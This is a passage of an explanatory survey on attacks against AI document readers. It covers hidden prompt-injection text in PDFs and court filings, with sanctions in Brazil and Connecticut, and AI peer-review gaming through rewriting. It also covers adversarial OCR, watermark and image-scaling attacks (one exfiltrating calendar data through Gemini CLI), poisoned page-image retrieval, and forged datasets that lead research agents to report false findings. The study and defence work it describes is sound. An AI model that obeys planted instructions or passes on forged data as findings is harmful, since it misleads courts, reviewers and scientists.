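Murray's PhantomLint looks for hidden text by comparing what the file contains with what a person can see. It first searches the text layer for passages that resemble common instructions to AI systems. For each suspicious passage, it renders that part of the page as an image, reads the image with OCR and compares the two texts. If S is the suspicious text and Δ is the text missing from the OCR result, the tool flags

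S ∩ Δ

If a paper about prompt injection quotes an instruction in visible text, the tool doesn't flag it, because OCR finds it too. The tool also doesn't flag an ordinary sentence that OCR misreads, because the sentence isn't suspicious.

Murray found that ChatGPT could read text outside the page area, even though a common extraction program skipped it. PhantomLint therefore looks beyond the visible page by enlarging it and switching on hidden layers before it starts its check.

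In Murray's tests, PhantomLint detected every method of concealment described above. It flagged all 113 real documents with hidden instructions and none of the six with visible ones. Of the 113, 65 were CVs, so job applicants also hide instructions. Among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, it flagged three, all wrongly, a rate of 0.09 per cent. It took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, so one laptop could check the 24,000 papers submitted to ICML in 2026 in about 19 days.

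The perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it looks, because Murray found most of those documents by searching for common phrases, and the tool's first step looks for similar ones. A hidden statement that doesn't resemble an instruction, such as one saying that Harrow owes no exit fee, would probably never reach the OCR step. Checking all the text would fix this but cause more false alarms from OCR mistakes.

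A simpler precaution is to give the model only the text that OCR reads from an image of the page. In Keuper's test, this removed the white and tiny text without anyone having to detect it. However, *CrackedPDFs* (2026) warns that attacks can also work through the rendered page, so a system that reads only images is still vulnerable to changes in the image.

### Persuasion in plain view

Comparing the page with its text layer does not detect persuasion through visible text. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let software rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction and discussion and rephrase its explanations, but not change its data, figures, equations or results. The software revised each paper in response to AI reviews for up to eight rounds, keeping only the revisions that improved the reviews. Across three AI reviewers, ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points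 out of 10, and 75.1 per cent of papers gained at least one point.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewriting only the abstract raised review scores by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4-mini, for about $1 and five minutes' work per paper. In Li and colleagues' tests, the hidden instruction did not raise any low-rated paper to 8 with GPT-5.4-mini. A model that resists hidden instructions can therefore still give a paper a higher score because of favourable wording.

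Human reviewers also reward clear writing, so a higher rating after a rewrite isn't necessarily a mistake. Yang and colleagues object that AI reviewers sometimes treated a better discussion of a limitation as if the authors had fixed the limitation itself. The software's edits broke no conference rule and resemble the revisions honest authors make before a deadline.

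## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

Courts expect lawyers to make their case in words that the other side can read and answer. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States punished people who had hidden instructions to AI systems in their filings. The judges had to decide who was responsible, and whether an attempt deserved punishment even if no AI system had followed the instructions.

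### The petition in Pará

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on an ordinary claim from a man who said he had worked for years without a formal contract. The claim was worth R$842,500.87. His lawyers' petition contained a sentence in white letters on a white background, which told any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever else anyone asked of it. Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior fined the two lawyers who had signed the petition 10 per cent of the claim's value:

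0.10 × R$842,500.87 ≈ R$84,250, or about US$16,000

The judge also reported the lawyers to the state bar association. The law allowed a fine of up to 20 per cent, according to *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an analysis by Sagin, head of the AI committee at the bar association of Mato Grosso, another Brazilian state.

Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar. Santos Junior held that this rule protects legitimate advocacy and does not cover sabotage of the courts. He fined the lawyers and not their client because only a lawyer may draft such a petition. He also ruled that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, so nobody had to prove that it had misled an AI system. This would often be hard to prove, because an investigator would have to run the same tool on the file with and without the hidden sentence, and the tool might have changed since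 then.

Two later articles refer to the same Brazilian case, although they can give the impression that there were two. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), published in August, mentions lawyers whom a Brazilian labour court had fined earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reported a fine for two lawyers as news on 1 November, but it quotes the command from the May ruling, including its misspelling of the Portuguese word for "attention".

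### Galileu and the intended target

Galileu is a generative AI tool that helps Brazil's labour judges and their staff read case files and draft rulings. Accounts differ on its part in the discovery. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu with finding the passage and raising the alert, and Tom's Hardware also credits the court's AI. Sagin writes that the court noticed irregularities in the document and exposed the sentence by changing the font colour. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that the passage was discovered as Galileu processed the petition, and that a court clerk changed the colour.

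Lerer's version could reconcile the other two, because a tool that extracts every character from a file may show its users a sentence that is invisible on the page. But the accounts are too inconsistent to be good evidence that court tools can recognise such attacks. None of these writers reports that Galileu obeyed the instruction.

The instruction's wording also fits an AI system that the defendant's lawyer might use to draft a reply. It makes little sense as an order to the court's own tool, because the defendant, not the judge, contests the petition and challenges the claimant's documents. Lerer nevertheless describes the court's AI as the target, and Santos Junior treated the text as an attack on the justice system. Sagin lists the defendant, the defendant's lawyer and the court as possible targets, which is reasonable because the sentence addressed any AI. The opposing side was probably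 the main target, although a tool drafting a ruling might conceivably have treated the documents as undisputed.

The defendant never answered the claim, so there was no reply to weaken. The claimant won part of what he asked for.

### The motion in Connecticut

The plaintiff in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a privacy and discrimination case, represented himself. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks the court to rule against a defendant for failing to take a required step. The chief clerk had already denied him one. The motion contained instructions in white three-point type, under the heading and again at the end, for any AI model to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

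Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that a person at the court noticed more white space in this motion and another of the plaintiff's filings than in his earlier ones. After the court found the hidden text, Judge Walter Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain why he should not face sanctions. The plaintiff hid nonsense text in his reply. On the morning of the hearing, he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video. Spader asked him what the link was without clicking on it.

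The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. He told Koebler that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the instruction, or an AI system would encounter it and so confirm that the court used one. The court disproved this by finding the text without AI. Even if the court had used AI, a ruling in the plaintiff's favour would not have shown whether an AI system had influenced it. A request for an unusual but harmless phrase, like those that ICML's organisers hid in papers, would have been a better test and would not have favoured either side.

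No AI tool at the court had read the motion. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) reports Spader's statement that Connecticut's Judicial Branch does not use AI to review filings or decide cases. Spader added that lawyers and parties may use AI, but there is no report that the defendant's lawyers ran this motion through an AI tool.

In a decision dated 6 August, Spader revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so he must now file on paper or in person. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes this as probably the first sanction of its kind in the United States. The sanction also prevents the plaintiff from hiding instructions in white text as he did before, because white text leaves no mark when printed on white paper.

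### Why a hidden message does more harm in court

In a lawsuit, each side files documents that its opponent and the judge have to read. A company, by contrast, can refuse a supplier's attachments if it distrusts them, and a journal can turn a paper away.

The right to be heard also requires that each party be able to see and answer whatever might influence the judge. In Spader's words, influence must happen "openly, on the record, where the other side may hear it and respond". He compared hiding the text to arranging for an automated agent to communicate covertly with a juror.

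Suppose Harrow and Delmont end up in court over the £400,000 exit fee. Harrow argues that Delmont waived the fee and that the amount is excessive in any case. Delmont's filing contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to leave out the waiver argument, so the judge, who relies on an AI summary of the whole case, never sees it. Harrow would have little reason to suspect this, because a judge who doesn't mention an argument may have found it weak. Without the original summary, Harrow would also struggle to prove the omission on appeal.

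Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, raised this possibility in 2025 in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* He had read about white text in academic papers and wondered whether courts would be next, with their software processing text that the judge doesn't see. Hidden text could tilt a summary towards one side, make an automated check approve a defective filing, or move a case to the front of the queue. The last two need no false statement about the dispute, so a judge who carefully checked the facts could still miss them.

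Schlegel called the article a thought exercise and said he hoped it was wrong. He acknowledged he was no security expert, that AI tools might be harder to influence than he thought, and that vendors might already remove hidden text. The two rulings confirm that people would try hiding instructions in filings, but they don't show that the trick works on a court's tools. Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested it, some models flagged the hidden text and others did not.

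Sagin's description of Brazilian systems gives some reason to doubt that vendors have solved the problem. LexIA, a tool used by the state courts of Mato Grosso, loads case files automatically and can pass them to different commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. Sagin found nothing in its public documentation about a filter that separates visible from hidden text. The main protection is a national rule that a person must review everything the AI produces. A reviewer who checks the output against the file should catch a false statement, but an omission, like the exit fee missing from Harrow's summary, is harder to notice.

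Brazil's national store of court records, Codex, held about 3.6 billion documents in plain text in 2023. Sagin expects any future audit to find hidden commands there easily. Auditors could search for phrases typical of such commands, but they would need the original file to show that a sentence had been invisible.

### Punishment as a defence

Punishment works better in court than in most places where AI systems collect text, because a filing normally carries a name and a date, and a lawyer can lose their licence. It is hard to fine the unknown author of a web comment that ends up in a training corpus, or the operator of a propaganda site in another country.

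Brazilian authorities have suspended and fined lawyers over hidden instructions. The bar association in the state of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). In the state of Paraíba, a lawyer received fines totalling R$32,800, and an appeal judge refused to suspend them, PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reported in June. On 1 October, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 who was defending someone accused over the riots of 8 January 2023, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

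These later cases do not prove that the Pará fine failed to deter anyone. Some of the lawyers may have filed before May, and courts that had heard about the ruling were probably looking harder for hidden text. Deterrence failed more clearly with the Connecticut plaintiff, who kept hiding text while he was already facing sanctions. He had no licence to lose, and his messages suggest he did not take the proceedings very seriously.

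For someone who does weigh the risk, much depends on the chance of detection. Suppose that courts found one hidden instruction in ten. The expected fine in the Pará case would then have been

0.10 × R$84,250 = R$8,425

or 1 per cent of the claim. If the lawyers stood to receive 30 per cent of any award, an instruction that raised the expected award by about R$28,000 would have covered this cost. The maximum fine would double that figure, and so would finding two instructions in ten. A suspension could cost a lawyer much more than either, which makes the measure in Rondônia a stronger deterrent than the fines.

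Nobody knows the detection rate, because the only known cases are those that somebody noticed. In Connecticut, the clue was a patch of white space, which a more careful author could have avoided. Lerer, who writes mainly about Argentine law, warns that Argentina's courts have no procedure for finding hidden instructions, so the absence of known cases there is weak evidence that people rarely use them.

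Even when a court finds hidden text, the person who filed the document may not have put it there. Santos Junior could attribute the petition to the lawyers because drafting it was their job, but that reasoning would not work for an exhibit. If Harrow's lawyers submitted Delmont's PDF as evidence, they might not know it contained Delmont's hidden line, and a court that automatically punished them for filing it would be punishing the victim of the attack.

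### Guidance for courts and lawyers

Some Brazilian guidance is older than the Pará ruling. In 2025, Rondônia's state court called for detailed logs, vulnerability tests before new systems go into use, and forensic examination of suspicious files. CIJMG, a centre that advises state judges in Minas Gerais, published *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) on 5 May, a week before the ruling. The centre recommends using AI only for limited jobs such as summarising and extracting information, with a person checking all the output. It also suggests that judges ask a party whether a petition contains a hidden instruction before imposing the kind of fine used in Pará.

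CIJMG also offers judges a standard instruction for their AI tools, but part of it conflicts with this advice. The tool must ignore commands in the parties' documents and report any it finds, which is sensible. It must then draft a section condemning the responsible party and setting the fine at the legal maximum. A language model would therefore assign blame before the accused has answered, although CIJMG says elsewhere that judges should never delegate the weighing of evidence to AI. A judge would have to approve the draft, but a judge in a hurry might approve a mistaken accusation.

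In July, the state court of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais guidance and a federal court's security protocol (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026). IAB's *Indicação nº 61/2026* (2026), a proposal within a Brazilian lawyers' institute, proposes common standards for identifying and recording hidden commands while preserving the right to be heard. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino argue in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* that a court's failure to detect hidden commands violates the national rules on AI in the judiciary.

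In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the US law firm Holland & Hart recommends that lawyers check the text layers of both their own filings and their opponents', because courts do not always disclose how they use AI. These checks should catch simple white text, but they leave self-represented litigants who have never heard of a text layer at a disadvantage.

Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* instead calls for tools that assess only what a human reader can see. Thomson Reuters has an interest in the answer because it sells legal AI, but the principle is sound, and CIJMG similarly proposes filters that remove hidden text before the AI reads a file. Unlike a fine, such a filter works no matter who wrote the text. The court would still have to keep the original file, because the hidden text is evidence against its author.

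## Altered page images: attacks on text recognition and on models that read pages as pictures

A filter that gives an AI system only what a person can see removes hidden text, but software must still turn the visible page into words. An attacker can interfere with this step by changing the image. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, showed that slight changes to the picture of a printed word could make an OCR program read its opposite, such as "fire" where a person saw "hire".

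### Turning a word into its opposite

The program was Tesseract, a popular free OCR tool that had recently begun to use a neural network to read a whole line of text at a time. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and t′ the text the attacker wants. The attack searches for the x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖² + c · [−log p(t′ | x′)]

The first term measures how much the pixels have changed. The second is large when the network gives the target text a low probability, and the constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would make the target text more probable. The attacker's software adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats the calculation, in this case 1,000 times per word.

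Song and Shmatikov altered images of words so that Tesseract would read them as their opposites. They tested 120 pairs of opposites with similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 fonts and styles. Tesseract returned the opposite word 79 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the font. Similar spellings require smaller changes to the image, which matters because Tesseract rejects images that look too noisy.

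The substitute also has to make sense in the sentence, or someone reading the output will notice the error. Replacing "fired" with "hired" in "They carelessly fired the barn" produces nonsense, and a new date must match the day of the week given with it. The researchers made Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" in an invitation from Hillary Clinton's published emails, and "increase" as "decrease" in a statement about US forces in Afghanistan. If a scan of Harrow's contract led the software to read 30 days' notice instead of 90, the transcript would also look normal.

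These errors carried over into later analysis. The researchers altered images of film reviews, and a program then classified the transcribed text as positive or negative. On 250 reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the program's accuracy fell from 100 to 5 per cent, and on 250 from IMDB it fell to zero. The researchers had chosen reviews where the same word changes had already fooled the program in plain text, so the test shows that altered images can deliver such changes, but not that every review is vulnerable. The substituted words didn't need to make sense, because no person read the transcript.

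The attacker needed complete knowledge of Tesseract, including how it prepared images. The altered images did not work on an older version of Tesseract or on two other OCR programs. One of those, OCRopus, converts every pixel to pure black or white, which erased nearly all the changes. Tesseract still read one altered image of "superiority" as "inferiority" after the researchers printed and scanned it, but the alteration had to be about five times as large as usual, and Tesseract rejected most images with changes that big.

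### Forged answers without a transcript

Many newer systems work from the page image without first transcribing its text. A vision-language model divides the image into small patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and generates an answer from these numbers and the question. An attacker can therefore try to change the answer directly, without first making the software misread a particular word.

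In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two small models that answer questions about documents, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 invoices with five questions each. In one version of the attack, they could change the brightness of every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8 steps for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. Pix2Struct then gave the attacker's answer to a chosen question nearly 100 per cent of the time, and Donut just under 80 per cent.

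In the other version, they changed only a square in the bottom right corner, where a stamp or logo might go. Each edge of the square was 15 per cent of the length of the page's shorter side, so it would cover about 1.6 per cent of an A4 page. Changes inside it could be much stronger, up to 96 steps. The attack still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20 per cent of the time on Donut.

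Answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same, so a clerk who checked the supplier's name and the invoice date might conclude that the system had read the invoice correctly. Forging several answers at once was harder. With Donut, the success rate was close to zero even for two answers.

The attacker must know the model, how it prepares images and the exact question it will be asked. An automated invoice system may ask the same question about every invoice, which would make the last requirement easier to meet. The forged images still worked after the researchers saved them as files and loaded them into unmodified copies of the models. The researchers did not try printing or scanning the images, and they did not test any defences.

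The researchers used stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry" as their target answers. They say the method extends to false amounts, which is plausible but untested. A "No Answer" result would probably send an invoice to a person for checking, while a believable false total might lead straight to a payment.

### A watermark that confuses the reader

An attacker who doesn't know what question a model will be asked about a page can still make the page hard for the model to read. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across page images and altered only the pixels inside its letters. They chose changes that made the model's internal representation of the page differ as much as possible from that of the clean page.

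The test covered 5,349 questions on 1,285 pages. Among questions that each model had answered correctly on the clean page, the altered watermark led to a wrong, irrelevant or missing answer 96.8 per cent of the time with Qwen2.5-VL and 71.9 per cent with InternVL2.5. An ordinary watermark of the same shape did so 4.0 and 8.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Fifteen volunteers judged about 98 per cent of the attacked pages fully readable, compared with 99 per cent of the clean ones.

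The watermark could succeed without covering much of the text. When the researchers placed it almost entirely in the blank parts of the page, it still succeeded 99 per cent of the time with Qwen, though only 22 per cent with InternVL. They also attacked MinerU2.5, a parser that first locates the blocks of text on a page and then reads each one. Its error score, where 0 is a perfect transcript, rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 with the altered one. In a smaller test on 200 pages, the researchers gave the parser the block positions from the clean page, and the score fell from 0.85 to 0.07. This shows that the watermark mainly disrupted the step that locates the text.

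This attack requires access to the internals of the model's visual component and, for Qwen, about 17 minutes of computing per page. The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. Resizing the page protected one model well but the other poorly. The table shows the attack's success rates, in per cent, when the researchers limited the length of the page's longer side. In the adapted version, they prepared the watermark for several sizes.

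| Longer side, in pixels | Qwen | Qwen, adapted | InternVL | InternVL, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 97.6 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| 1,920 | 25.3 | 40.9 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| 1,600 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| 1,280 | 16.6 | 32.9 | 48.9 | 63.9 |

Random resizing would make the final size harder to predict. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) includes it among the defences it tests, along with blank padding around the image, because both can disturb an attacker's pixels without changing what the picture shows. Random resizing probably would not protect every model, since the attack on InternVL worked about half the time or more at every fixed size.

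Some attacks require less knowledge of the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns page images into text, using only the text it returned. In their pilot experiments, the model repeated text, stopped early or output its instructions, all of which are much easier to notice than a changed date.

### One page image in a searchable store

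Some document stores keep pictures of pages instead of extracted text, which preserves charts and tables. The search uses embeddings of whole page images, and a vision-language model writes the answer. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted a single altered page in such a store.

A PoisonedRAG passage has one part for the search and another for the answer, but here the same pixels must do both jobs. The attack therefore minimises a weighted sum:

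2 · L(search) + L(answer)

The first part falls as the page's embedding moves closer to the target question and further from other questions. The second falls as the model becomes more likely to give the false answer to the target question and the right answers to the others. Each pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255.

The researchers used two public collections, one with 1,000 page images and 100 questions about AI, and the other with 1,538 page images and 52 questions about restaurant companies' sustainability reports. They combined three search models with three small vision-language models that answered the questions: SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B. The table gives the results on the first collection for an attacker who knew both the search model and the answering model. The ranges cover the three answering models.

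| Search model | Page ranked first | Page in top five | Similarity to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.89–1.00 |
| GME | 60–80 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.97–1.00 |
| ColPali | 40–60 per cent | 80–100 per cent | 0.55–0.80 |

Each ranking figure comes from only five runs, so 60 per cent means three successes. The last column is a similarity score, not a success rate. It measures how closely the answer resembled the attacker's when the model received only the planted page, and 1 means the exact wording. Attacks that failed completely still scored about 0.46, presumably because the false answers were about the same subjects as the true ones. The lowest ColPali score, 0.55, is therefore barely above that of a failed attack.

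Shereen and colleagues also tried to make one page that would cause a system to refuse every question. With CLIP-L, an older general-purpose model, the page ranked first in the search results for 90 to 98 per cent of questions not used to prepare the attack. It never ranked first with GME or ColPali, which are both suited to searching documents.

These pixel-level attacks required knowledge of the models. When the attacker prepared the page on different models, it never reached the top five. Asking a commercial AI system to draw a misleading page worked better. Pages from GPT-5 ranked first in only 20 to 40 per cent of runs, but when a model received one, its answer scored 0.63 to 0.88. These pages contained visible false text, so they are more like the false passages in a text store than like altered pixels. *Vis-Poison* (2026) describes a similar approach in which one model plans a believable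 edit to a genuine picture, an image editor makes it, and another model checks that the result supports the wrong answer. Because such edits are visible, resizing the image is unlikely to remove them.

The simplest defence was to read more pages. With SmolVLM as the answering model, an attack prepared for a system that reads one page failed when the system read five. An attack prepared for five pages had no effect with GME or ColPali, the two better search models, but succeeded to some extent with CLIP-L. The CLIP-L result supports the researchers' conclusion that reading more pages doesn't guarantee safety.

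Rewording the question made little difference except with ColPali, which ranked the page first 20 per cent of the time, down from 60. The researchers left JPEG compression for future work. They expect that a majority vote among answers from separate pages, as in RobustRAG, would easily detect a single planted image, but they did not test this.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack that exploits how systems shrink large images before a model reads them. The images in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* look harmless at full size, but an instruction appears when the system shrinks them.

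Shrinking an image replaces many pixels with one. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. If the software reduces the width and height to a quarter, it keeps

1 / (4 × 4) = 1/16, or about 6 per cent of the pixels

When software shrinks an image by keeping about 6 per cent of its pixels, an attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small image, while the other 94 per cent dominate what a person sees at full size. Another common method, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them much more weight than others. Trail of Bits changed the most heavily weighted pixels in dark areas of a picture, so that the reduced image showed black letters on a red background.

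The company used such an image to send a user's calendar data to an attacker through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user only had to upload the picture, because the assistant was configured to act in other programs without asking. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. The article gives no success rates.

The attacker must know how the product shrinks images but doesn't need to know the model's internals. The company worked out the shrinking method by sending each system test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying how they came out. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, instead let software adjust the image based on the model's replies. They report success rates of 87 and 91 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their abstract gives 84.5 per cent, and they used only 20 images.

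Neither article tests printing and scanning a page, which would probably defeat the original attack because the scanner creates a new grid of pixels that doesn't line up with the attacker's.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found a version that survives recompression. They used an image generator to blend words into textured scenes such as leaves or woven cloth. They then counted how often a model missed the words at 512 by 512 pixels but found them after heavy shrinking. Across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, the average rates were:

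64 by 64 pixels: 58.8 per cent
128 by 128 pixels: 17.7 per cent
224 by 224 pixels: 6.9 per cent
336 by 336 pixels: 5.6 per cent

The attack poses little threat to document reading. At the smallest size, a page with 50 lines of text would have little more than one row of pixels per line, so the system couldn't read the genuine text either. Systems that found the attacker's words also rarely followed them. Web-browsing agents took an action the attacker wanted in about 4 per cent of trials, compared with about 2 per cent for comparison images.

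In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68 per cent without them and between 67 and 69 per cent with them. A detector called ScaleGuard compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if words appear consistently only in the smaller ones. It cut the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent when the attacker had adapted to the detector. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, but with so few images the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4 per cent.

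### Showing people what the model received

Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If a system must change an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio, one of the products Trail of Bits attacked, displayed the original image while the model received the reduced one. Trail of Bits considers it more important that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

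A preview of the reduced image is a sensible defense against the scaling attack, because the instruction is legible in it. But someone has to look at the preview, and a company that processes thousands of invoices automatically has nobody to do that. A preview also wouldn't expose a forged answer or an altered watermark, since the version the model receives still looks like a normal page.

### Comparing several readers

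Another defence is to have two or more programs read the same page and flag any disagreement. This may work because an image altered to fool one program often fails to fool another, as happened with Song and Shmatikov's altered words. Watermarks that Han and colleagues prepared for Qwen caused errors in 12.3 per cent of InternVL's answers, compared with 9.5 per cent for an ordinary watermark. Watermarks prepared for InternVL caused errors in 11.4 per cent of Qwen's answers, compared with 5.2 per cent for an ordinary watermark.

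The readers need to differ enough that the same altered page is unlikely to disrupt both. Watermarks prepared for an InternVL model with 8 billion parameters disrupted half of a smaller InternVL model's answers, and watermarks prepared for one version of the LLaVA model disrupted 66 per cent of another version's answers. Harrow would gain much more from pairing a vision-language model with a conventional OCR program than from running two sizes of the same model.

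Shereen and colleagues came closest to testing this defence when they asked a second model to judge whether the retrieved page was relevant and supported the answer. Two of the three models they tried as judges rejected nearly all the attacked answers. An attacker who knew which judge was in use could prepare an image that it accepted, but the other judges did not accept that image. A company therefore has some reason to keep its choice of second reader private.

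Comparison also produces false alarms, because readers make ordinary mistakes. In *AIRRI* (2026), GOT-OCR misread about 19 to 20 per cent of the characters in slightly altered lines that researchers had cut out of their pages, while EasyOCR and Tesseract misread roughly 4 to 6 per cent. On whole pages, GOT-OCR's error rate was close to zero, so much of the disagreement came from its difficulty with isolated lines. Even accurate readers would disagree often on long documents. Suppose that two readers each get 1 per cent of fields wrong, independently, and so disagree on about 2 per cent. For an invoice with 20 fields, the chance of at least one disagreement is

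1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

Comparing only the total and the bank account number would reduce this to about 4 per cent and still protect the fields a fraudster would most want to change.

Developers can also train a single model to cope with altered text. Song and Shmatikov thought this would be difficult for OCR because its output could be any string of characters, and no training set can cover every string. *ArmorOCR* (2026) reports progress on a related problem, text that people can read but models tend to misread. Its training method improved results on a new set of 383 such images, with little loss on ordinary text.

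## Falsified datasets given to AI research agents

An AI system can read a file correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the numbers in it are false. Scientists now use AI agents to search for datasets, write and run the code to analyse them, and draft the findings. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested what these agents do when one of the datasets they can find is forged.

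The attacker copies a public dataset, alters the copy, writes a misleading description and uploads it to a site where researchers share data. An honest scientist then gives an AI agent a research question. The agent finds the forgery on its own, analyses it and reports the attacker's conclusion as a finding. The researchers who describe this attack call it indirect data poisoning and know of no real case. They compare it with corporate campaigns like that of Brown & Williamson, the tobacco company that wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo. Companies used to need ghostwriters and academics willing to sign the papers, but an attacker who falsifies a dataset needs neither and can later cite the findings of scientists who have no connection with the attacker.

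### Five topics and ten forgeries

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of five topics, one researcher forged two versions of a real dataset, with opposite aims.

| Topic | Uploaded to | Genuine data | The two forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | Kaggle | No significant recent change, up to 2021 | Gap widening or narrowing since 2021 |
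| Immigration and fertility in Europe | GitHub | No strong link | Strong negative or strong positive link |
| Generative AI and motivation | Open Science Framework | Motivation falls on later tasks without AI | Motivation rises, or falls further |
| Police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia | Open Science Framework | Rate roughly steady, up to mid-2018 | Rate falling or rising since 2018 |
| Safety of self-driving cars | Hugging Face | Fewer accidents than human drivers, by raw count | More dangerous, or safer still |

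The forger added rows, changed values or created a companion dataset, and always wrote false documentation. None of the forged material contained instructions to an AI system. The paper calls the forger's two aims "reject" and "exaggerate", but in three of the topics the genuine data show no clear trend or link, and both forgeries contradict them.

Another researcher independently wrote three prompts for each topic. The minimal prompt was one neutral sentence, the targeted prompt added some directions on method, and the critical prompt asked for a critical analysis that considered competing findings and possible pitfalls. No prompt mentioned a dataset. The team ran every combination five times:

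3 agents × 5 topics × 2 aims × 3 prompts × 5 repetitions = 450 runs

The team stored the forgeries in private repositories to keep them off the open web. It gave the agents a search tool that returned the forgeries alongside the platforms' public datasets and labelled all of the results public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the results of each run. A researcher classified 45 of the runs by hand and mostly agreed with it.

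### From a question about hiring to a false trend

The genuine hiring dataset is a collection of published studies. Many such studies measure the callback gap, the difference between how often employers respond to majority and minority applicants. One forged version adds invented studies from after 2021 in which the gap widens, along with a description and data-processing code that support this trend.

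The minimal prompt asks for research on "the recent state of discrimination in workplace hiring". The word "recent" probably helps the attacker, because the forgery has figures for the years after 2021 and the original has none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the genuine gap was 10 percentage points in every year from 2018 to 2021, and that the forger added gaps of 12, 14 and 16 points for the next three years. A straight line through the genuine years is flat. Through all seven years, its slope is

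Σ (year − 2021)(gap − mean gap) / Σ (year − 2021)² = 28 / 28 = 1 point per year

The scientist would receive a report that hiring discrimination has grown steadily since 2021. The agent's arithmetic is correct, and a colleague who reran its code would get the same answer. In some runs, agents explained surprising findings by combining real research with claims from the forged description, which made the source of the error very hard to trace.

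### What happened in the 450 runs

The agents downloaded the forgery in 84.2 per cent of runs. In 49.6 per cent, false results reached the findings with no caveat and no sign that the agent had noticed anything wrong, which the researchers call full success. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent never downloaded the forgery | 71 |
| Agent downloaded it, but no false results followed | 108 |
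| Agent identified deliberate manipulation | 4 |
| False results, with a caveat or a partial detection | 44 |
| False results, with neither | 223 |

Agents flagged a problem with the data in 27 runs, or 6 per cent, but in 23 of these they attributed it to honest error. The forged fertility dataset, for instance, came with baseless claims about cause and effect. Some agents criticised these claims for confusing correlation with causation but didn't consider why somebody had written them.

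Full success is slightly broader than a false conclusion because it also counts runs in which only the statistics were false. Agents drew a false conclusion in 61.3 per cent of runs with the minimal prompt and 26.7 per cent with the critical one. If the rate for the targeted prompt was between these two, the overall rate of false conclusions was between 38 and 50 per cent.

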